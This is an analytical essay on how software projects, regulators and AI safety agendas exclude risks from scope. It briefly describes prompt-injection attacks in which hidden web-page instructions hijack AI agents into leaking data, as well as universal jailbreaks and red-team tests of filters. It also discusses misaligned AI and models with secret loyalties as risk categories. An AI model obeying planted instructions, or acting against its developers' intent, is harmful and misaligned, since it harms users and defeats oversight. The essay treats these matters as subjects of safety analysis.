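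The label "physically-local attacks" is a little misleading, because the reason for excluding them is the attacker's control of the account. A thief who takes a locked laptop has physical access but may not control the account. The engineers recommend full-disk encryption for this case, along with screen locks and separate accounts for people who share a computer. For public computers, they say there is "almost nothing" a user can do.

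They also narrow the exclusion where the reason for it is weaker. They may treat it as a vulnerability if an attacker who already has some access can use Chrome to gain higher privileges on the machine. On ChromeOS, Google's own operating system, the browser is more closely tied to the system and can offer stronger guarantees. A way for a local user to get around an employer's restrictions may therefore count as a security bug there, though it generally wouldn't on Windows.

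The six questions give similar results for the two projects.

| Question | WireGuard: disguising traffic | Chromium: local attackers |
|---|---|---|
| What is left out? | Hiding that the traffic is WireGuard's | Anyone with control of the user's account |
| Why? | It would complicate the program, and other software can do it | No application can stop them |
| How large is it? | No estimate | No probability, but the attacker has "total control" |
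| Who has it instead? | Software in a layer above | The user, with tools from the operating system |
| Who accepts it? | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What would reopen it? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

In practice users accept both risks when they install the software, probably without reading either page. Even without a reopening condition, the engineers can change their minds. In August 2019 Chromium added fingerprinting, the tracking of people through distinctive features of their browsers, to its threat model and marked the change with a dated notice. The change was partial, because the engineers treat fingerprinting as a privacy bug, and privacy bugs don't qualify for rewards under their vulnerability programme.

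### Bug bounties and what they exclude

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws within its stated scope. Exclusions directly affect incentives, since a researcher who finds an excluded flaw may get nothing for it. Microsoft Edge's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* opens with local attacks because researchers often submit them even though they don't qualify.

Scope exclusions can make rejected reports traceable, though few make them as easy to count as Chromium's exclusion of local attacks. Island's *The Chromium Security Paradox*, a post by a company that sells its own browser, complains that Chromium's staff often label such attacks out of scope. Their replies often link to the same FAQ explanation, so Island could search the public bug tracker for that link and compile a list of the rejected reports.

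OpenAI (2023) announced its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. The scope list, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a further, verifiable effect on security. Getting ChatGPT to explain how to do "bad things" would not earn a reward by itself. The stated reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. OpenAI still asked people to report these issues, without payment, on a separate form.

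Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says the company was already paying for model safety issues through an invitation-only scheme before the expansion. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (8 August 2024) therefore seems too strong in reporting that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. The expansion offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer forbidden questions across a wide range of topics. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes another invitation-only round in May 2025. The maximum reward rose to $25,000, and the scope narrowed to jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

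OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026, almost three years after it first excluded them. By then its security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The new programme covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This test is close to the reason OpenAI gave for the exclusion in 2023, but the company now finds that more problems pass it.

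OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes. On 9 July 2026 it made its bounty for biological risks permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, had criticised the secrecy rules of OpenAI's 2023 bounty in an interview with TechTarget. She argued that flaws a company decides not to fix may still be dangerous and that the public should know about them. Her objection also applies to the biological risk bounty, because a private bounty may reduce the residual risk, but outsiders can't tell how much is left.

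Chromium's engineers make a similar distinction for the AI features in Chrome. They don't count "misleading, misaligned or unsafe model output" as a vulnerability, and ask users to report it through the product's feedback buttons. But if a web page contains hidden instructions that make the AI leak information or take unintended actions, the engineers may treat that as a security issue. That case involves an attacker, a separate victim and an identifiable action, much like an ordinary browser attack.

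### What carries over to AI

Naming an attacker works well for deliberate misuse. A tester would not know where to start with the claim "Our model won't help anyone build a biological weapon." Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which the company gave 183 people ten forbidden questions and invited them to break a filter designed to block such requests. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and an attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten questions in detail. A critic who thinks five detailed answers would be bad enough can dispute that specific threshold. Exclusions of particular attackers can be just as concrete. Anthropic's safety framework, for example, leaves out some insiders.

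Conventional bug reports work less well for systems that respond differently each time. OpenAI's 50% rule excludes an attack that hijacks an agent one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes seven has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). One attempt against each of 10,000 users would hijack about 1,000 agents. The rule presumably helps staff confirm reports, but it's a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

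The assumption that both computers are uncompromised is a bigger problem. If a model acts against its user's wishes, the user is like someone corresponding with a computer that an attacker controls, and encrypting the conversation doesn't help. Designers who adopt the standard internet threat model unchanged would exclude this risk from the start. Arkko and Farrell's proposal to plan for other parties that may not act in the user's interests is a better starting point.

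Many AI exclusions don't name an attacker. If a company says that it doesn't address its models' effects on employment, no attack can show that the exclusion was a mistake. Evidence would have to come from years of labour statistics, in which the effects of one company's models are hard to separate from other causes. Unfair answers about job applicants are easier to check, because a tester can submit the same application many times under a man's name and a woman's name and count the differences. Measurement can replace attack when the harm is visible in the model's output, but it helps much less before release when the harm depends on what millions of people and firms later do with the model.

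Security engineers can also test the reason for an exclusion. Chromium excludes attackers who control the user's account on the grounds that no browser can withstand them, and someone could refute that by building a browser that does. Attackers can also prove such judgements wrong, so it is worth following what later happened to the non-goals of the anonymity network Tor and to physical attacks on protected processors. The usual reason for excluding a broad social harm is that someone else should handle it, which no experiment can refute. The remaining questions are who owns the excluded harm and when the exclusion should be reopened, and WireGuard and Chromium offer AI developers little to copy on either.

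## Regulatory impact assessments and effects left without a number

The developers of WireGuard and Chromium don't estimate the size of the risks they exclude. Governments generally expect officials who write a regulatory impact assessment to estimate each important effect of the rule, in money where they can. Officials still describe many effects only in words, without a figure.

### How an effect loses its number

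Officials begin with the problem and a baseline, which is a forecast of what will happen without the rule. They list the options and the likely effects of each. They then count every effect in its own units, such as deaths or tons of pollution, convert the amounts into money, and give less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. Finally, they compare the totals and check how much the result depends on uncertain assumptions.

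An effect may be left without a number because officials have no estimate of its size or no monetary value for it. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) describes several US rules with the first problem. The Department of Justice put the cost of its rules against prison rape at $468.5 million a year and had a dollar value for each rape avoided, but it would not estimate how many rapes the rules would prevent. The Department of Agriculture put the cost of healthier school lunches at $3.189 billion but gave no figure for the benefits, because it lacked evidence on how the new diet would affect obesity.

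Some assessments put numbers on only some of the effects. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that limits on living organisms in ships' ballast water would cost $92 million a year and bring benefits of $141 million to $240 million. It added that it couldn't estimate most of the benefits, because nobody knew how likely the organisms were to invade US waters or how much damage they would do.

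Failing to put a dollar value on an effect harms the reader less than failing to count it. Anyone can weigh "forty fewer people will lose their sight" against the rule's cost, even without a dollar value, which is much harder to do with "the rule will improve eye health."

### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews agencies' analyses of major rules and sets out how to do them in Circular A-4. The current text dates from 2003. Under the circular, officials who can't quantify an effect should describe it, explain why they have no figure and indicate which of the unquantified effects matter most. OMB also recommends a break-even analysis, which works out how large those effects would have to be to change the result. In a memo introducing the text, OMB asked for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's impact exceeds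 a billion dollars.

In its draft of the 2003 text, OMB warned officials not to use effects without numbers as "trump cards", especially where the measured totals overwhelmingly favoured one option. The Center for Effective Government objected in *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* that an agency would apparently have to show net benefits in dollars before anything else could count. In *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*, the group called the final wording an improvement but doubted it would matter in practice.

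According to Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the Biden administration's OMB published a draft revision of the circular in April 2023 and a final version that November, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. Agencies are now back to the 2003 text. The draft had cautioned that relying on "a materially incomplete monetized" analysis could mislead. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB dropped this sentence and kept a milder warning that such an analysis might not adequately summarise an option's net benefits. Kenkel, commenting on the draft, had complained that its treatment of effects without prices departed from standard practice.

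The European Commission has Better Regulation guidelines and an accompanying toolbox of methods. Officials screen a proposal for economic, social and environmental impacts and for effects on fundamental rights. They should quantify the significant ones where feasible and explain why when they can't, with effort proportionate to the stakes. The toolbox also includes multi-criteria analysis, in which officials score each option on several scales without converting everything into euros. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission, reviews the drafts and can reject them.

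Two proposals from American scholars would require more than a description. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) suggests a four-part statement for any outcome whose likelihood officials can't quantify with confidence. Officials would admit that they can't, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible evidence and give their own evaluation. Masur and Posner would go further and have officials guess a number, then collect evidence after the rule takes effect and update the guess. That resembles a reopening condition, which most declarations lack. A guessed number would also give critics a figure to attack from the first day, which may be why officials prefer to describe the effect in words.

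### Break-even analysis

Suppose a safety rule costs $200 million a year and has $120 million a year in counted benefits. It would also save lives, but nobody knows how many. For the rule's benefits to match its costs, the lives saved would have to be valued at $80 million a year.

US agencies price such gains with the "value of a statistical life". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains that this is the price people put on small reductions in their own risk, and not what a person is worth. If people will pay an average of $120 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $120 × 100,000, or $12 million. The calculation is then

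($200 million − $120 million) ÷ $12 million ≈ 6.7

The rule must prevent about 7 deaths a year to pay for itself. If the hazard kills 400 people a year, the rule would have to prevent just under 2% of those deaths, which most people would probably find plausible. If the hazard kills five, the rule can't pay for itself by saving lives, even if it prevents every death.

The method also works for a rare disaster. Say an AI rule costs $500 million a year and is meant to prevent a harm of $1 trillion:

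$500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0005

The rule has to reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 0.30% to 0.25%. The required reduction depends heavily on the assumed size of the harm.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Cut in yearly chance needed to justify $500 million a year |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |
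| $10 trillion | 0.005 percentage points |

A sceptic and a supporter of the AI rule can now tell whether their disagreement affects the decision. If the sceptic expects a cut of 0.1 points and the supporter expects 1 point, both should accept the rule, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the sceptic expects only 0.01 points, the disagreement does affect the decision, and they can focus their argument on the size of the cut.

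Break-even analysis can't show whether the rule would achieve the cut. Sunstein, in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, notes that officials sometimes can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. In that case, officials have a precise threshold of 0.05 points but no estimate to compare with it. Break-even analysis is therefore most convincing when the threshold is so extreme that almost any sensible estimate falls on the same side of it.

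It can also make a rule look better than it is. If the AI rule delays useful products worth $300 million a year and officials leave that cost out, the true threshold is 0.08 points. Each analysis also covers only one rule. Twenty such rules, each justified by the same trillion-dollar disaster, would together have to cut its yearly chance by one percentage point. If that chance was only 0.5%, the rules can't all pay for themselves, although each assessment might look reasonable alone.

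### How often the numbers are missing

In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, Hahn and Dudley (2007) scored 74 US assessments, the largest sample for this purpose at the time. Many lacked basic information such as monetised benefits or meaningful alternatives to the chosen rule. Masur and Posner compiled all the major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. They found "countless" failures to fully value costs and benefits, and concluded that in most cases the agency could have monetised at least part of what it left out.

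Gaps remained common a decade later. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites an OMB report to Congress on 30 major rules reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer money. For 11 of them (36.7%), agencies "did not quantify either costs or benefits". That phrase could include rules that quantified only one of the two as well as rules that quantified neither.

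European scrutiny bodies mostly publish broader quality scores. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Annual Report 2023* covers 50 impact assessments and finds that overall quality was about the same as the year before. The Board also tracks quantification separately, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) compares that year's drafts with those of 2017 to 2024. National bodies have been more critical. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) rates only 41% of assessments acceptable, against about 60% in recent years. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee reviewed 174 assessments since 2020 and called the decline in quality "disappointing" (RPC, 2025). These scores also cover the rationale for a rule and the plans for monitoring it, among other things, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that more numbers are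 missing.

Masur and Posner offer an explanation for the American gaps that is uncomfortable for defenders of plain declarations. They suspect that officials sometimes call a benefit unquantifiable when they could have estimated it. An agency that publishes a weak number may lose in court or have to defend the number against estimates from the companies it regulates, and a rule that fails its own cost-benefit test is embarrassing. This is what McGoey calls strategic ignorance, here in agencies that employ economists, though Masur and Posner present it as a suspicion and did not measure it.

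### Whether officials ignore what they can't count

The school lunch and prison rape rules are evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that effects without a number are ignored. Officials adopted both rules despite large costs and no total for the benefits, so such effects can justify a decision if the people in charge want them to.

A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule limited mercury from power plants at a cost of $9.6 billion a year. EPA put a dollar value on only one mercury-related benefit, about $5 million for avoided harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. It described memory loss, heart disease, damage to the immune system and harm to wildlife at length, with citations, but gave them no dollar value. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, and Justice Scalia wrote that one would not call it "even rational" to impose billions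 in costs for a few dollars in benefits.

Masur and Posner probably overstate the case when they call the missing numbers "fatal to the regulation". The legal fault was that EPA had not considered costs before deciding to regulate, and the Court also noted that EPA's wider analysis counted $37 billion to $90 billion a year in benefits, largely from reductions in other pollutants. But the opinion does show that readers can overlook pages of careful description when they have a ratio of 1,920 to 1 to quote.

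Leaving benefits unquantified can also weaken a rule that easily passes a cost-benefit test. The EPA estimated net benefits of $49 billion to $84 billion by 2030 for its Clean Power Plan, a limit on carbon emissions from power stations, but left several gains to health and the environment out of that estimate. The estimated benefits were enough to justify the plan, but Masur and Posner point out that including the omitted gains might have justified a stricter one.

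It is unclear how much numbers generally influence regulatory decisions. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* quotes Hahn and Tetlock, who surveyed the research and found little evidence that economic analysis has changed regulation much overall. If officials often disregard the figures they have, supplying the missing ones may change fewer decisions than economists hope.

### EPA stops pricing cleaner air

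A better test came in January 2026, when EPA removed numbers that it had been publishing for decades. It was issuing a rule to limit nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, many of which generate electricity. These gases help form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, no more than 2.5 micrometres across), which damage the heart and lungs. EPA wrote in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It will continue to count emissions.

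Under EPA's earlier method, analysts used tons of emissions to estimate concentrations in the air, then deaths and illnesses, and then their value in dollars. The announcement concerns the last step, but the economic analysis published with the rule (EPA, 2026) also omits the case counts. It reports tons of nitrogen oxides and then describes asthma, bronchitis and premature death in words, without estimating the number of cases or their dollar value.

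The analysis puts figures on compliance costs and fuel savings, and at a 3% discount rate it reports net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. The savings come from a looser limit for some large, efficient turbines, which burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides. From 2027 to 2032, EPA's yearly figures add up to 1,752 fewer tons under the tightened limits and between 987 and 1,972 more under the loosened one. The net change could be anything from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220, so even the direction of the health effect is uncertain. The fuel savings also cover each turbine's 30-year life, while the table of emissions stops in 2032.

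EPA's figures still allow a rough break-even calculation for the tightened limits. The limits cost $23.2 million before discounting, or about $13,000 for each ton of nitrogen oxides avoided by 2032, so their benefits exceed their costs if a ton does more than $13,000 of harm. The real threshold is lower, because EPA thinks it has overestimated the costs and the equipment will keep working after 2032. An agency that distrusts every estimate of health benefits could publish the break-even figure without endorsing any of them.

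EPA's main reason for the change is that earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision". It criticises single estimates, especially those made by multiplying tons by a national average benefit per ton, which ignores local air chemistry and how many people live downwind. It also doubts the gains from making air cleaner than the national standards require. EPA says the policy will last "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". This is a kind of reopening condition, but EPA names no measurement that would satisfy it. It promises peer review of any new methods.

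Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, answered most of these points. EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for years, using software that produces a spread of results as well as a central figure, and several scientific panels had reviewed its methods. The national standards are a policy choice and don't mark a level below which the air is harmless. EPA itself wrote in 2024 that studies continued to support a link between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold. The institute also objects that EPA gives cost uncertainty only a few lines and still publishes the costs. That seems the most damaging reply, since a principle against false precision ought to apply to costs as well as benefits.

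EPA's better argument is its objection to per-ton averages, since a ton of pollution released beside a city hurts more people than a ton released in a desert. But this is a reason to publish a wide range or to model the specific places, and leaving the estimate blank doesn't represent the uncertainty any better.

It is unclear how much the health benefits that EPA left without a number were worth. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the analysis for the 2024 proposal put long-term health benefits at up to $670 million. The final rule cuts emissions by much less, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* points out, so that figure doesn't measure what EPA left out in 2026. It also can't be shown that the missing numbers changed the decision,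 because a new administration with different aims might have loosened the limits anyway.

The numbers mattered to how EPA defended its decisions in public. When it tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, EPA promised in the first paragraph of its press release up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. An official making the same case from the 2026 turbine analysis would have no figure to cite.

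Outsiders have since estimated some of the missing numbers for a larger rule, as defenders of declared gaps would predict. EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September 2026. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than double the cost savings EPA claims. It also attributes 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 to a wider set of finalised and proposed rollbacks for vehicles and power plants. The institute could make these estimates because it already had its own models of both industries, but it published them on 3 November, when the repeal was already final.

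### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had given a first draft a negative opinion before approving a heavily revised one. The Commission compared five options, from voluntary labels to requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and voluntary codes for the rest.

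The Commission estimated the costs in euros but described the gains to safety and fundamental rights in words. It expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification to add another €3,000 to €7,500. Firms using such a system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The Commission could easily have added a break-even analysis. Leaving users' costs aside, the supplier pays €9,000 to €14,500 per system. Suppose a serious failure, such as a program wrongly rejecting hundreds of applicants, does €1 million of harm. The requirements would then break even if they cut the chance of such a failure over the system's life by 0.9 to 1.45 percentage points. Readers might dispute the €1 million, or object to putting a monetary value on discrimination at all, but they would know how much the requirements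 had to reduce the risk to justify their cost.

The assessment does not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, though these rules matter most for advanced AI. Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations that followed, so they could hardly have been declared as an exclusion in 2021. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary, so an assessment can go out of date without anyone having to reopen it.

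On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the rules for high-risk systems would apply up to 16 months later than planned, depending on when standards and other support become available. The package came with the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which also covers the changes to data and cybersecurity law. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment.

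The missing figure matters more when a rule is delayed. Firms can add up the compliance costs they avoid for 16 months, but the 2021 assessment contains no figure for the protection people lose in that time. For the hypothetical AI rule that costs $500 million a year, a 16-month delay saves about $667 million. If the rule would have cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.5 percentage points, the delay also adds about $6.7 billion in expected harm, and an analysis that counts only compliance costs would report the $667 million as a net gain.

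## AI safety research agendas and funding calls

An AI safety research agenda lists problems that its authors plan to study or want others to study, while a funding call offers money for such work. No official has to approve an agenda, so its authors can leave out any topic without explaining why, though many do give reasons. Exclusions in a funding call affect incentives much as those in a bug bounty do, because researchers who propose excluded work have to find money elsewhere.

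### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues), its plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan concerns AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers only incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", because waiting for one to happen before acting would be too dangerous. A fatal car crash doesn't count, since crashes happen regularly. The plan leaves the exact threshold for society to decide.

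They sort the risks by the kind of defence each one needs.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes | In scope |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend | In scope |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | Out of scope, because severe harm is much less likely |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Out of scope, because a developer can do less about them |

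Summaries can easily omit these decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper as a "systematic and comprehensive approach" that explores all four areas, "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment". A reader could reasonably conclude that the company had less extensive plans for the other two. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, a newsletter on AI research, wrote that DeepMind "tackles" all four.

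### Are severe mistakes unlikely?

Shah and colleagues argue that testing and other standard safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and expect these practices to work about as well on AI. They also suggest making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and deploying it in stages.

They say severe harm from mistakes is "significantly less likely" than from misuse or misalignment, but they don't estimate the risk. They concede that the human record looks good partly because harm must be very serious to count as severe.

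The comparison with people is weakest where many copies of one model do the same job. Suppose the same rare fault appears at 1,000 power stations, each with a human operator. If each operator has an independent 1% chance of misreading it, about ten will get it wrong, and the chance that a hundred do is practically zero. If the operators are instead 1,000 copies of one model that all react in the same way, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies will misread the fault. Deploying in stages helps only if the fault turns up while few copies are running.

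The argument also assumes that developers will "continue to apply" safety engineering to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees that such practices should significantly reduce accidents when developers implement them properly, but adds that AI development often follows the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI research gives too little attention to designing systems so that hazards don't exist.

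Shah and colleagues name two settings in which a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without understanding the danger, and armed forces might deploy AI despite the risks because they are competing with rivals. That competition could also lead them to cut short the tests on which the case for excluding mistakes depends. The case is therefore fairly convincing for a power company with time to test its software, but much less so for weapons. The paper's own reasoning better supports excluding mistakes only outside research and the military.

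### Are structural risks someone else's job?

Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category" and say each one often needs its own approach. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that keeps dictators in power, and a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. Solutions often require new norms or institutions, and people may first need a political discussion about what would count as a solution.

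Much of this is persuasive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford to meet their basic needs. Much of the risk management would then have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people. A chatbot company can't run a public welfare system, and most voters probably wouldn't want it to. But the size of this category of risk is a reason to give it more attention.

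Shah and colleagues also say that structural risks develop slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. But elsewhere they find it plausible that AI will speed up research so much that people have "very little calendar time" to react. If a change in the job market that once took 20 years takes four, and a new law still takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, legislators have time for one attempt instead of six.

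The paper doesn't abandon structural risks completely. It points out that better methods for training a model towards any chosen target would give regulators something to demand of developers. But it leaves developing solutions to "future work" and doesn't specify who would do that work.

### Risks deferred until there is more evidence

The plan also postpones some risks. One is goal drift, in which a model that reasons at length while in use revises its concepts and therefore its goals, so that its earlier training no longer keeps it safe. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that models' reasoning was much less powerful than this would require. They also defer the new risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because they don't know what capabilities it would have. The plan likewise defers risks from an AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

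This amounts to saying that nobody knows how to address these risks yet. Shah and colleagues argue that precautions based on little evidence can turn out to be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They expect to notice the dangers in advance, because AI capabilities don't usually jump when computing power and research effort grow steadily. But this approach only works if safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research.

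They come close to stating a condition for bringing goal drift back into scope. They want researchers to keep monitoring how well models learn new tasks on the fly, so that someone notices when the risk becomes more plausible. But they don't give a test score that would trigger the change, or say who should do the monitoring.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, raises a different objection in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He worries that decisions that look good now may later leave people unable to steer. If so, waiting for evidence is risky even when researchers see the danger in time, because the best remedies may no longer be available.

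### Gradual disempowerment

One structural risk has a small literature of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI staging a takeover. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, all three depend less on human participation, which weakens the incentives to serve human interests. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, but that reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. The effects can reinforce each other, since economic power influences politics and culture, and the result could be effectively irreversible.

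The paper came out before DeepMind's plan, and Shah and colleagues cite it when they put the problem out of scope. The early work on the problem therefore can't be a response to their exclusion.

Some of the follow-up work is easy to start. In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, one of the paper's co-authors lists open problems and expects that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of language models, and AI companies can contribute to such research because they hold most of the records needed. It argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift even while people are still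 nominally involved.

Other parts of the problem are as difficult as DeepMind suggests. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues want research to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, to find the tipping points, and to measure which remedies work. The paper adds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. It also warns that people may not notice the disempowerment until they have ceded authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as limiting excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence, but these are aims more than methods.

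Researchers also disagree about the theory behind gradual scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and says they all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) takes them seriously and argues that safety researchers shouldn't limit themselves to catastrophes, because declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could also lead to a catastrophe.

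### Power concentration

Power concentration means that a small group gains control, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone gaining it. DeepMind's risk categories cover power concentration poorly. Suppose the leaders of an AI company secretly train a model to help them take over a government. This isn't misuse or misalignment, because Shah and colleagues define both as harm against the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, because the leaders and the model know what they are doing. It isn't a structural risk either, because those are harms that nobody intends. A rogue employee might count as a misuser, but the plan has no category for a developer that intends harm.

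Shah and colleagues say that their four areas aren't exhaustive, but they don't declare this gap. Outsiders have particular reason to want a developer to declare it.

In 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited proposals in twelve areas, including methods for detecting secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves one person or group, and policies that AI companies could adopt to limit their own power. Longview expected grants to typically be $100,000 to $2 million a year, initially for 6 to 18 months. Its focus on company policies is further evidence that developers can help address such risks.

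Longview also has exclusions. It wanted applicants to focus on extreme power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". On autonomous weapons, it was less interested in compliance with the laws of war or the risk of a crisis escalating. A project on gradual disempowerment could fit under its political economy heading, which includes mass unemployment and governments that no longer depend on their citizens for revenue. But a study of how AI-made culture weakens human influence would be a poor fit if no small group gained power as a result.

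### The joint call on AI agents

On 11 June 2026, fourteen months after publishing its plan, Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents, built by different organisations, behave together (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). This research returns to part of what the plan had excluded. Harm from such interactions can be a structural risk in Shah and colleagues' sense, because every agent may work as intended while the group causes damage. The other partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic science funder; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity; the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says the partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems and want to fund work on those that would otherwise "fall through the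 gaps".

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten exclusions from its funding call. It opens with three possible reasons for excluding a topic: other people are pursuing it, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical focus. The foundation doesn't say which reason applies to which topic, although several entries include their own explanations. The foundation excludes commercial products because it thinks philanthropic money should go to work that markets wouldn't do. It also excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, unless that work has a clear safety motivation.

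Power concentration is excluded because technical work on who can deploy more capable agents is "a distinct agenda", but the list doesn't specify whose. An applicant could have turned to Longview, but only if they already knew about it and applied within three weeks, by its 2 July deadline. That timing also makes it unlikely that Longview was responding to the exclusion.

The call is less clear about policy research. The list rules out purely conceptual or policy-oriented work with no technical element, but the call's FAQ gives a narrower example, research "focused on advocating for specific policy or legislation". A legal scholar's proposal to compare two liability rules without recommending either would be ineligible under the list, but the scholar might conclude from the FAQ that it was eligible.

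### How Schmidt Sciences revised its list

In its 2024 draft agenda, *SAFE-AI*, Schmidt Sciences listed five exclusions and promised to revisit them. It has since published its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, so readers can see what changed.

| Excluded in 2024 | Reason in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find flaws) | Good engineering, but not basic science | Out only if unconnected to the science of robustness |
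| Ethics, policy and governance | Separate grants by Schmidt and others | Policy and governance still out |
| Formal verification | Doubtful that it works, and ARIA plans to fund it | No longer on the list |
| New methods for making AI safer | Some will emerge from other funded work | Largely in, but safeguards such as filters are out |
| Catastrophic risk | None | Out only for certain direct tests of dangerous capabilities |

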